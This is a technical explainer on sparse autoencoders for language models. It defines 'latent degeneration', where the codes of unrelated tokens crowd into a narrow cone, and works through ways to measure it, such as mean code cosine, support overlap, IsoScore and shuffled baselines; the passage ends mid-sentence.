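# Latent degeneration in sparse autoencoders: when the codes of different tokens point the same way

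## What is a sparse autoencoder's code, and what does it mean for codes to degenerate?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one, usually a language model, to make the larger model's internal state readable. For every token (a word or a piece of a word), each layer of the language model computes an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The SAE turns that list into a much longer one, the token's code, in which almost every entry is zero. It then rebuilds the activation from the few nonzero entries. Each position in the code is a feature (many papers write "latent"), and researchers hope each feature will track one recognisable thing, such as Korean text or the names of cities.

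Codes are useful only if they reflect the differences between tokens. In latent degeneration, an SAE's codes crowd into a narrow cone, so the codes of two unrelated tokens point in nearly the same direction. Researchers had described a similar crowding in language models' own vectors by 2019, several years before SAEs became a standard tool for studying those models.

### Why researchers train sparse autoencoders

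Single neurons in a network are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to unrelated inputs like these are called polysemantic. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, or combination of neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats superposition as unproven for large language models, because polysemantic neurons can also arise in a network with enough neurons for all its features.

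If the hypothesis is right, an activation $x$ is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature on this token, and $b$ is a fixed offset. There are more unknown strengths than numbers in $x$, so the equation has many solutions. Sparsity, the requirement that most strengths be zero, makes the problem tractable. Classical methods search for the best strengths separately for each input, which is too slow for language models, so an SAE learns an encoder that estimates them in one step.

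Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. A year later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). Researchers hope to use SAEs to monitor a model for a particular feature, or to change the model's behaviour by changing that feature's value.

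### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the two steps that the common designs share. For an activation $x$ with $n$ entries and an SAE with $m$ features, where $m$ is usually several times $n$, they amount to

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

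The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ holds one direction per feature. The dot product of that direction with $x$, plus a bias, gives the feature a raw score. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the raw scores to zero, and what remains is the code $f(x)$. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ also holds one direction per feature, the $d_i$ of the earlier sum. It multiplies each direction by the matching entry of the code and adds the results to a fixed bias. Training minimises

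$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $S$ penalises codes that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets how much that penalty counts. Some designs add a further term that revives inactive features.

The designs differ mainly in $\sigma$ and $S$. In the oldest design, $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, and $S$ is the L1 norm, which here is the sum of the code's entries. The L1 norm is used in place of a count of the active entries, which would match the goal better but has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot reduce it. The L1 penalty makes every active value too small. It can also be lowered without making the code sparser, because halving the code and doubling the decoder directions halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues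 prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at one.

Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero. Bussmann and colleagues relaxed that rule in BatchTopK, which keeps the $n \times k$ largest scores in a whole batch of $n$ tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. One such SAE used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold and sets any score below it to zero. Training penalizes the number of active features directly, using an approximate gradient because the function jumps at the threshold.

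An invented SAE with four features shows the rules at work on two tokens, "river" and "seven". (In practice each rule would also lead training to different weights, and so to different raw scores.)

| Rule | Code of "river" | Code of "seven" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, before any rule | (−1, 0.2, 3, 1) | (−0.5, 2, 0.1, −2) |
| ReLU | (0, 0.2, 3, 1) | (0, 2, 0.1, 0) |
| TopK, k = 2 | (0, 0, 3, 1) | (0, 2, 0.1, 0) |
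| BatchTopK, k = 2 | (0, 0.2, 3, 1) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.5 | (0, 0, 3, 1) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |

TopK keeps the score of 0.1 on "seven" only because it always keeps a fixed number of scores. None of the rules leaves a negative entry in a code, so the cosine similarity of two codes (1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular) cannot be negative.

None of these losses contains a term for how similar two tokens' codes are. Accurate reconstruction requires different codes for different activations, since identical codes produce identical reconstructions. But the angle between those codes can be small, because a small difference on top of a large common part can be enough to reconstruct each activation accurately.

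### Code and dictionary

A code belongs to one token. A million tokens have a million codes. The dictionary, the full set of decoder directions, belongs to the SAE and stays fixed once training ends. Suppose that activations in the example have three entries and that the dictionary is

$$d_1 = (1,0,0), \quad d_2 = (0,1,0), \quad d_3 = (0,0,1), \quad d_4 = (0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$$

With the JumpReLU codes and no bias, the decoder rebuilds "river" as $3d_3 + 1d_4 = (0.6,\,0.8,\,3)$ and "seven" as $2d_2 = (0,2,0)$. Codes have four entries here and decoder directions have three, so they are vectors in different spaces. Two codes can also be dissimilar when the decoder directions they use are similar. Directions $d_2$ and $d_4$ have a cosine of 0.8, but the codes of "river" and "seven" have a cosine of zero because they share no active feature.

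### How researchers judge a trained SAE

The two most common measurements follow from the training loss. L0 is the average number of active features per token. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives 20 to 200 as the range in which earlier work found the most interpretable features. The fraction of variance unexplained is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. It is zero for a perfect reconstruction and one for an SAE that does no better than guessing the average. Gao and colleagues report the same quantity as normalised mean squared error.

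A related score, loss recovered, measures how much of the language model's ability to predict text survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation, relative to replacing the activation with zeros. This score can make an SAE look better than it is. The 16-million-feature SAE scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

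Other tests evaluate the features themselves. Sparse probing picks the few features, often just one, whose average values differ most between texts with and without a known property, such as positive sentiment. It then tests how well a simple classifier can detect the property from those features alone. In automated interpretability scoring, a language model writes a description of a feature from examples that activate it, then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. The score is the accuracy of those predictions. SAEBench, a suite of eight tests, includes both methods and also tests whether researchers can remove or alter one concept without disturbing others. Karvonen and colleagues ran it on more than 200 SAEs and found that SAEs with better sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably do better on the more practical tests.

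*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a starker example, using synthetic data where the true features are known. Three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a code describes its token well. None of the eight SAEBench tests directly measures how similar the codes of different tokens are, so an SAE could do well on the usual measures without anyone having checked whether its codes point in nearly the same direction.

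### Crowded vectors in language models

The concern with crowding comes from research on word embeddings, the vectors that a language model stores for the words in its vocabulary. In 2019, Jun Gao and colleagues (a different group from the one behind TopK) described a "representation degeneration problem", in which these embeddings end up in a narrow cone. *Shrink the longest* (Kudrjashov, Karpik and Klyshinsky, 2025) recounts the explanation. Many models use the same vectors to read words and to predict them. A rare word is almost always the wrong prediction, so training keeps pushing its vector away from most of the model's hidden states, and the vectors of rare words all move in roughly the same direction. Kudrjashov and colleagues add that this explanation is far from complete.

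In the same year, Kawin Ethayarajh also found that contextual representations, the vectors a model computes for a word in a particular sentence, lie in a narrow cone in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Such uneven spread is called anisotropy. Ethayarajh measured it by averaging the cosine similarity over randomly chosen pairs, a method that *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) still uses. If unrelated inputs already score close to one, a high cosine between two related inputs is little evidence of their relation.

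In 2021, William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate cosine similarity. For example, two vectors of 768 entries might share a value of 100 in one entry and have unrelated values of about 1 in the rest. The shared entry contributes 10,000 to the dot product and the other 767 roughly cancel out, so the cosine is about 0.93. The vectors look nearly identical by this measure, although they agree on only one entry. A high average cosine can therefore come from a general loss of variety or from a single oversized coordinate, and the two would need different remedies.

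Researchers disagree about whether anisotropy is a fault. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that it may be inherent to self-attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information across tokens, and that a perfectly even spread can conflict with grouping inputs into classes. The paper's own account is that some anisotropy is a by-product of ordinary learning. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved around less during training than those of rare ones (a correlation of about −0.5 with log frequency). The pattern was weaker in the smaller of two EuroBERT models and slightly reversed on average in the larger. A few directions, estimated from the models' activations, also carried an unusually large share of the training gradient.

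Reducing this crowding brought little benefit in at least one set of experiments. Kudrjashov and colleagues fine-tuned two models on two language tasks with an added loss term that spreads representations out. For BERT on a paraphrase task, the share of the vectors' total squared length along the strongest direction fell from 0.68 to 0.49, and the task score fell slightly, from 0.892 to 0.889. The largest gain in task score across the four comparisons was from 0.575 to 0.588. These vectors are activations, not SAE codes, but the result is a reason not to assume that less crowded vectors are more useful.

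### What it would mean for codes to degenerate

The same idea applies to SAEs through the mean code cosine. This is the cosine similarity between the codes of two different tokens, averaged over many pairs. Latent degeneration means that this average is high for unrelated tokens.

In the four-feature SAE, a single feature is enough to make two codes point in nearly the same direction. Suppose that feature 1 becomes active at strength 10 on every token. The code of "river" is now (10, 0, 3, 1) and that of "seven" is (10, 2, 0, 0), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.93. The dictionary and the three entries that distinguish the tokens have not changed, but those entries are now small compared with the part that all codes share.

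Codes could also point in similar directions without any one oversized entry, if the same group of features were active at similar strengths on every token. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between adaptive sparsity, where the set of active features changes from input to input, and fixed sparsity, where all inputs share one set. They count adaptive sparsity as a main advantage of SAEs. An SAE with fixed sparsity would in effect be an ordinary, narrower autoencoder with many unused entries. Its codes could still differ, because the shared features could vary in strength from input to input.

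Degeneration is easy to confuse with several better-known faults of SAEs. One is dead features, which are active on no token or almost none. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead in SAEs trained without countermeasures. Dead features waste capacity, but a feature that is zero in every code doesn't change the cosine between any two codes, because it adds nothing to their dot product or their lengths. The two problems may still occur together, since some of the conditions that kill features may also produce features that are active on every token.

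A polysemantic feature responds to several unrelated things. This fault in one feature's meaning can make a particular pair of codes overlap when they should not, but it need not make codes similar in general. Codes could also be crowded together even if every feature, including the one that is always on, had a clear meaning.

Duplicate features are two or more dictionary entries that stand for the same concept. Researchers look for them by comparing decoder directions rather than codes, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) does. Duplication can even make codes less similar. If one token activates the first copy and another activates the second, their codes may have a cosine of zero although both tokens contain the same concept.

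"Latent degeneration" is a descriptive phrase that SAE papers do not appear to use. The section on SAE failures in the survey by Barez and colleagues has headings for dead features, duplication, absorption and splitting (in which specific features take over some or all of a general feature's role), instability between training runs, and doubts about whether SAEs find the true features. It has no heading for codes of different tokens that point the same way.

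Other papers use similar words, often with different meanings. In *Aligned Training* (2026), "degeneracy" refers to a loophole in the L1 penalty, where codes shrink and decoder directions grow to compensate. In *Sparse Coding with Multi-Layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* (2021), "collapse" also refers to codes shrinking, whereas cosine similarity ignores length. "Smoothness collapse", in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), is closer to the meaning here. That design trains a group of high-level features to stay similar between neighbouring tokens, which risks making them constant everywhere, so its loss also discourages similarity between different samples.

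The clearest published case of different inputs' representations pointing the same way comes from a model that is not an SAE. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) reports a "directional collapse" in T-JEPA, a text model trained to predict its own internal representations. After training became unstable at step 9,340, the average cosine between the representations of different inputs approached 1. Work on SAEs has mostly measured related quantities, such as dead features and features that are active on a large share of tokens, so readers usually have to draw conclusions about the angle between codes from those.

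## How is the concentration of codes measured, and what value is high?

To compute the mean code cosine, take $N$ tokens and divide each code by its length, so that only its direction remains:

$$u_i = \frac{f(x_i)}{\lVert f(x_i)\rVert}$$

The division requires at least one nonzero entry, a condition that *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) attaches to cosine similarity in general, because a vector of zeros has no direction. The cosine of two codes is then the dot product $u_i \cdot u_j$, and the mean code cosine is

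$$\bar{c} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} u_i \cdot u_j$$

*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to the unembedding matrix, which converts a language model's final internal state into a score for each word in its vocabulary. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses the cosine between SAE codes differently. It trains SAEs on models that process both images and text, with a loss term that rewards a high cosine between the codes of an image and its matching text. A high value is desirable in this case because the image and text match.

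### From pairs of codes to one average vector

A sample of 100,000 codes contains about 5 billion pairs, but there is no need to compare them one by one. Let $\bar{u}$ be the average of the unit-length codes. Its squared length expands to

$$\lVert \bar{u} \rVert^2 = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i\Big) \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j u_j\Big) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \sum_j u_i \cdot u_j$$

The right-hand side is the average cosine over all $N^2$ ordered pairs. In $N$ of those pairs a code meets itself, with a cosine of exactly 1. Removing these self-pairs from the sum and dividing by the number of pairs left gives

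$$\bar{c} = \frac{N^2\lVert \bar{u} \rVert^2 - N}{N(N-1)} = \frac{N\lVert \bar{u} \rVert^2 - 1}{N-1}$$

The codes of "river" and "seven", with the always-on feature added, have a cosine of 0.935. The average over all four ordered pairs is (1 + 1 + 0.935 + 0.935)/4 = 0.9675, and the correction gives 2 × 0.9675 − 1 = 0.935. The correction matters most in small samples. For 100 mutually perpendicular codes, $\lVert \bar{u} \rVert^2$ is 0.01 although the true average is zero. Neuroscientists use the same formula to measure how consistently a neuron fires at one phase of a rhythm. *Striatal cholinergic interneuron membrane voltage tracks locomotor rhythms in mice* justifies the correction by noting that the uncorrected statistic tends to be too high when there are few spikes.

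The average vector also shows what a given value means. Since every $u_i$ has length one,

$$1 = \lVert \bar{u} \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert u_i - \bar{u} \rVert^2$$

In a large sample, the mean code cosine is the share of the codes' squared length (after scaling each code to length one) that comes from the component common to all tokens. The rest varies from token to token. At a mean cosine of 0.96, only 4% of the squared length distinguishes one token from another.

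The length $\lVert \bar{u} \rVert$ itself, called the resultant length, is the average cosine between a code and the mean direction. *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* (2025) uses it to measure how alike the directions of token vectors are. Its arccosine describes the width of the cone of codes as an angle. A mean code cosine of 0.25 corresponds to a resultant length of 0.5 and an angle of 60°, and a mean code cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 11°.

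Each entry of $\bar{u}$ belongs to one feature, and $\lVert \bar{u} \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries, so sorting features by their squared entries shows which ones produce the concentration.

### Why zero is the wrong baseline

For vectors that can have entries of either sign, zero is a natural baseline for the cosine, because positive and negative products cancel. SAE codes have no negative entries, as the definition in *Latent Terms* (2026) makes explicit, so nothing cancels and the baseline can be well above zero. For example, two long random vectors whose entries come from a bell curve around zero have an expected cosine of zero. Replacing their negative entries with zeros, as a ReLU does, raises it to about 1/π, or 0.32, although the vectors are still unrelated.

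Sparsity lowers the cosine similarity between the codes of different tokens, but it cannot make the cosine zero for every pair when there are many tokens. Two codes have a cosine of zero only if they share no active features. If an SAE has 3,072 features and 64 are active on each token, at most 48 tokens can have codes with no active features in common.

The chance level is easiest to derive for binary codes, in which an active feature has the value 1. Let each code have $k$ active features out of $m$. Its length is $\sqrt{k}$, so the cosine of two codes is the number of features they share divided by $k$. *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (2015) gives an example with 40 entries, 4 of them active in each vector and 3 of those shared, which makes the cosine 0.75. If all features fire equally often and the two tokens are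 unrelated, each active feature of one code has a probability of $k/m$ of being active in the other. The expected number of shared features is $k \times k/m$, and the expected cosine is

$$\frac{1}{k} \cdot \frac{k^2}{m} = \frac{k}{m}$$

If two codes each have 64 of 3,072 features active at random, they share about 1.3 features on average, or 0.021 of their active features. The number of shared features follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing cards without replacement, as *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Tensor PCA* (2020) states for random sparse vectors. *Distributed Representations Enable Robust Multi-Timescale Symbolic Computation in Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) derives a matching result for a related kind of binary code, where the expected similarity of two independent codes is the fraction of active entries.

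Real features do not fire equally often. Suppose feature $j$ is active on a fraction $p_j$ of tokens. Two independent tokens both activate it with probability $p_j^2$, so the expected cosine becomes

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_j p_j^2$$

This is exact when every code has $k$ active features and approximate when the number varies. The expected cosine is smallest when all the rates are equal, and a few frequent features raise it quickly. If 4 of the 64 active features are the same on every token and the other 60 are chosen at random from the remaining 3,068, the expected cosine is 0.081, nearly four times the earlier value. A long-tailed pattern raises it further. *Latent Terms* describes the vocabularies found in text-retrieval models as Zipfian in its title, meaning that an item's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank. If firing rates followed that rule exactly, with a cap at 100%,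 nine features would be active on every token and the expected cosine would be 0.29.

The gap between the measured mean cosine and $k/m$ shows how concentrated the codes are. Comparing the measured value with $\sum p_j^2/k$ does not show this, because for binary codes of independent tokens that formula is the true mean cosine written in terms of firing rates, and the two will match whether or not the codes are crowded. The rate-based formula is useful for chosen pairs, such as tokens from the same document, where comparing their mean cosine with it shows whether they share more features than the features' frequencies would explain.

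In a trained SAE, the codes of unrelated inputs can overlap far more than they would if all features fired at the same rate. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) recorded which features were active at the last token of 300 sentences in Gemma-3-27B, using SAEs with 16,384 features. Overlap was measured with the Jaccard index, the number of shared active features divided by the number active in either code. An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one scored 0.13 on average across the model's layers. At one middle layer, each code had about 22 active features, and equal firing rates would give a score of about 0.0007. For codes of that size, a score of 0.13 means roughly five shared features. Some of these may respond to the end of a sentence, since all the measurements come from that position. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase scored 0.39, so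 the overlap was still clearly higher for related pairs than for unrelated ones.

### A high cosine with few shared features

Actual codes are not binary, and the sizes of their entries can matter more than the number of features they share. For example, two codes from an SAE that keeps 64 features per token might share 4 features, each with the value 30 in both codes. The other 60 features in each code have the value 1.5 and are not shared.

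Only the shared features contribute to the dot product, which is 4 × 30² = 3,600. The squared length of each code is 3,600 + 60 × 1.5² = 3,735. Since both codes have the same length, their cosine is

$$\frac{3600}{3735} = 0.964$$

The two codes are almost identical by cosine, but they share only 4 of the 64 features active on each token. Their support overlap is 4/(4 + 60 + 60) = 0.03, and deleting the 4 shared features reduces the cosine to 0. A high cosine alone therefore does not show that the same features fire.

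Codes can have a low mean cosine even when they all use the same set of features. For example, (10, 1) and (1, 10) have the same active features, so their support overlap is 1, but their cosine is 20/101, or about 0.20.

### Companion measures

Several other measures describe how vectors spread over directions. They are easiest to compare on two invented populations of codes, both with 3,072 features. In the "always on" population, every code has the 4 large features at 30 and another 60 features, chosen at random from the rest, at 1.5. In the "half on" population, the 4 large features are active together on a random half of the tokens and zero on the other half, while the 60 smaller features are chosen and set as before.

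In the table, $A_i$ is the set of features active in code $f_i$, and $\mu$ is the average code. Centring means subtracting $\mu$ from every code. The values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ are the singular values of the matrix with one code per row, from largest to smallest. The square of each is the part of the codes' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The values $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ are the variances of the centred codes along their principal components. All results assume a very large sample.

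| Measure | Formula | Always on | Half on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean code cosine | mean of $u_i \cdot u_j$ | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Support overlap | mean of $\lvert A_i \cap A_j \rvert / \lvert A_i \cup A_j \rvert$ | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Centred cosine, mean | mean of $\cos(f_i - \mu,\ f_j - \mu)$ | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Centred cosine, standard deviation | spread of the same values | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Mean-norm ratio | $\lVert \mu \rVert / (\text{mean of } \lVert f_i \rVert)$ | 0.98 | 0.83 |
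| Top singular value's share | $\sigma_1^2 / \sum_k \sigma_k^2$ | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Top share after centring | $\lambda_1 / \sum_k \lambda_k$ | 0.0003 | 0.87 |
| Effective rank | $\exp(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k)$, with $q_k = \sigma_k / \sum_l \sigma_l$ | 2,060 | 2,345 |
| IsoScore | $(P-1)/(m-1)$, with $P = (\sum_k \lambda_k)^2 / \sum_k \lambda_k^2$ | 0.998 | 0.0001 |

The mean code cosine and the mean-norm ratio respond to an offset, a part that is the same in every code. The spread of the centred cosine, the top share after centring and IsoScore are unaffected by the offset and respond to uneven variance. The top singular value's share and the effective rank respond to both, because their usual formulas do not subtract the average first.

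**Support overlap** ignores the size of the activations, so it complements the cosine. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses a version of it, counting the active features that two tokens share. In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) divided that count by the number of active features and averaged it over all pairs of 13,500 verb tokens in GPT-2. They studied SAEs made of several smaller networks, or experts, and were concerned about "activation collapse", in which diverse inputs keep activating the same limited set of experts and features. That is close to latent degeneration, though their sample contained only verbs.

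Low overlap is not always a good sign. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a design that used one expert per token had low overlap between tokens but a highly redundant dictionary, and they call its apparent diversity misleading. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), even neighbouring activations can receive codes with no active features in common if the SAE is allowed too few features for the complexity of the activations. Low overlap then reflects how the SAE divides up the space, even though the inputs may be nearly the same.

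**Centred cosine** removes the shared offset, but its average is almost useless. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, showed that subtracting the mean makes the average cosine look perfectly even regardless of how the data are distributed. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, gives a short proof. Centred vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too. That squared length consists of $N$ self-pairs, which are positive, and $N(N-1)$ other pairs, which must cancel them. If all the centred vectors are equally long, the average cosine of the other pairs is exactly

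$$-\frac{1}{N-1}$$

The average centred cosine for 10,000 codes is −0.0001, whatever the codes contain. Abrahao withdrew evidence from an earlier version of the paper for this reason, and recommends examining the spread of the cosines instead. In the half-on population, for example, the centred cosines average zero, but each is close to either 0.87 or −0.87.

**The mean-norm ratio** uses the codes at their original lengths. If all the codes have the same length, its square equals $\lVert \bar{u} \rVert^2$. The measurements in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* come close to this relation, although they are of activations, not codes. The lowest ratios in any layer of its three models were 0.85, 0.92 and 0.97, which square to 0.72, 0.85 and 0.94. The lowest average cosines were 0.74, 0.84 and 0.94. When lengths differ, longer codes count for more. In the half-on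 population, the square of the ratio is 0.68, while the mean code cosine is 0.25.

**The top singular value's share** shows whether one direction dominates. Without centring, the share is similar in the two populations (0.96 and 0.93) because it cannot distinguish a constant component from one that varies. After centring, it becomes the share of variance along the first principal component (PC1), and the populations are at opposite extremes. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports the PC1 share alongside the average cosine when it compares the embeddings used to train SAEs.

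**Effective rank** estimates how many directions the vectors use. Kulkarni and colleagues compute it from the singular values, as in the table, then divide by the largest possible rank. By this definition, the always-on codes use about 2,060 of 3,072 directions, which looks healthy. Putting the squared singular values into the same formula gives 1.5 directions. The results differ because the thousands of directions with small singular values count for much more before squaring, so a reported effective rank means little without its definition.

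**IsoScore**, introduced by Rudman and colleagues, measures how evenly variance is spread over the available dimensions. It rotates the data onto its principal components, scales the list of variances to a standard length, and measures that list's distance from a list of ones. The result simplifies to the formula in the table, where $P$ is an effective number of directions. If the variance is spread equally over 5 of 9 dimensions, the score is (5 − 1)/(9 − 1) = 0.5. IsoScore ignores the mean by design, since isotropy in the strict sense concerns only variance. The always-on codes therefore score 0.998, almost the maximum, even though unrelated codes have a cosine of 0.96. Dead features leave every cosine unchanged but lower IsoScore, so an SAE with 90% dead features cannot score above about 0.1.

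IsoScore is also unreliable in small samples. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, drew samples from 250,000 points in 768 dimensions whose true score was 0.86, and found that the score came out too low unless the sample was much larger than the number of dimensions. Their revised measure, IsoScore\*, stayed stable with only 700 points because it blends the sample's covariance matrix (the table of variances and correlations) with one estimated from a larger separate sample. For an SAE with 131,072 features, that matrix would have 17 billion entries. It takes less computation to estimate $P$ from the centred cosines of pairs of codes. When centred codes have similar lengths, $P$ is close to one divided by the average squared centred cosine. In the half-on population, the centred cosine has a spread of 0.87, so $P$ is about 1/0.87², or 1.3 effective directions.

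No one appears to have established a threshold for any of these measures above which an SAE's codes stop being useful, and work on language models suggests caution about looking for one. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small language models and compared their performance with the effective rank, average cosine and isotropy of their unembedding matrices. The measures largely captured the same thing, but none reliably predicted performance, and batch size and weight decay strongly affected the effective rank. A mean code cosine is therefore best described as "high" relative to a stated baseline, for an SAE of the same width and sparsity.

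### A measuring procedure

The main estimate should come from pairs of tokens in different documents. Nearby tokens share a topic and often a language, so we expect their codes to be similar. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared natural documents with a control that joined sentences from different documents, and found that features persisted longer in the natural ones. Within-document pairs are worth measuring separately, because they should be more similar than cross-document pairs in a healthy code. The shortcut through $\bar{u}$ mixes both kinds. With ten equally long documents, about a tenth of all pairs come from within a document, so it is better to draw one token from each of many documents. Pairs in which both tokens are the same word are also worth measuring separately.

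Earlier studies of activations and embeddings used from 1,000 pairs, in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026), to 100,000, in the work of Rudman and colleagues. To estimate a mean, 10,000 independent pairs are usually enough. If individual cosines have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error with that many pairs is 0.002.

Each code should come from a single token. Averaging over a passage before comparing codes keeps what all the tokens share and shrinks the rest, so longer passages look more alike. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) derives this effect for activations by modelling each one as a shared vector plus random noise. Karne found a related problem when combining SAE features by taking each one's maximum over a whole sentence. The overlap between sentences came close to 1, even for unrelated pairs.

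Language models often produce an extremely large activation at the first position in a text, whatever the token is, and the code there may be unusually long as well. This has a limited effect on the mean code cosine, which gives every code the same length, but it can dominate measures based on raw lengths. If the first code in a 128-token text is 100 times as long as each of the others, it accounts for about 99% of the total squared length, and the top singular value's share then mostly reflects that one code. The simplest remedy is to leave first positions out of the main figures and report them separately.

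The mean cosine should also exclude codes with no active feature, and their share of the sample should be stated. ReLU, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs can all produce such codes. Counting their cosines as zero would make the codes look more distinct than they are. With 10% of codes empty, only 81% of pairs have two nonempty codes, so a true mean of 0.50 would appear as about 0.41.

A shuffled baseline replaces the chance formula for binary codes with one that respects the actual sizes. The useful shuffle for this purpose keeps each code's values but assigns them to randomly chosen features. It preserves sparsity and the mix of large and small values, and it removes any tendency for the same features to fire. The expected cosine after this shuffle is

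$$\frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{\sum_l f_l(x_i)}{\lVert f(x_i)\rVert} \cdot \frac{\sum_l f_l(x_j)}{\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}$$

For codes with 4 large and 60 small features, the concentration expected by chance is 0.004, well below the 0.021 for binary codes, because most of each code's length lies in a few entries that rarely coincide with those of another code. The measured concentration of 0.964 is more than 200 times the 0.004 expected by chance.

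A second shuffle moves each feature's values between tokens. It preserves how often and how strongly each feature fires but breaks the links between features. An always-on feature still fires on every token after this shuffle, so the always-on population would still score 0.96. The shuffle can therefore show whether tokens in the same document are more similar than the features' overall frequencies predict, but not whether the codes are well spread. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar comparison for overlap between features. Because rare features overlap little by chance, it draws 20 random sets of tokens for each feature, each as large as the set on which that feature fires.

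The last step is to report the whole distribution of cosines, for example as a histogram or percentiles, together with the support overlap and the features that contribute most to $\lVert \bar{u} \rVert^2$. The half-on population has a mean code cosine of 0.25, but a quarter of its pairs are at about 0.96 and the rest are close to zero. Small groups can have almost no effect on the mean. If 1% of tokens, perhaps rare ones, all had the same code, pairs within that group would make up only 0.01% of all pairs and could raise the mean by at most 0.0001.

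## How does similarity between codes differ from similarity between features?

SAE papers report several kinds of cosine similarity, and the same value can be good in one paper and bad in another. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* counts two features of one SAE as redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine of at least 0.7. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use the same threshold to decide that two training runs have found the same feature, a good result. Neither cosine measures how similar the codes of different tokens are.

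| What is compared | What a high cosine means |
|---|---|
| Codes of two tokens | The codes are nearly interchangeable. This is normal for related tokens and a fault for unrelated ones. |
| Decoder directions of two features in one SAE | Both features add nearly the same vector to the reconstruction. They may be duplicates, or both may contain part of a third feature. |
| Encoder directions of two features in one SAE | Both features respond to the same direction in the activation, although different biases can make them fire on different tokens. |
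| Activation patterns of two features | The features fire on the same tokens at proportional strengths. They may be redundant, or their concepts may really occur together. |
| Matched features from two training runs | Both runs found the feature, so it is reproducible. |

The order of an SAE's features is arbitrary, so comparing two runs requires matching their features first. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features on the same activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, changing only the random starting weights. They matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of features were shared.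 For a larger SAE trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was about 30%. A high percentage of shared features would not rule out crowded codes, since a feature that fires on every token could be one of them.

### Codes are rows, activation patterns are columns

Codes and activation patterns come from the same table of numbers, with one row per token and one column per feature. The mean code cosine compares rows. A feature's activation pattern is a column, its value on every token. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define the activation similarity of features $j$ and $k$ as

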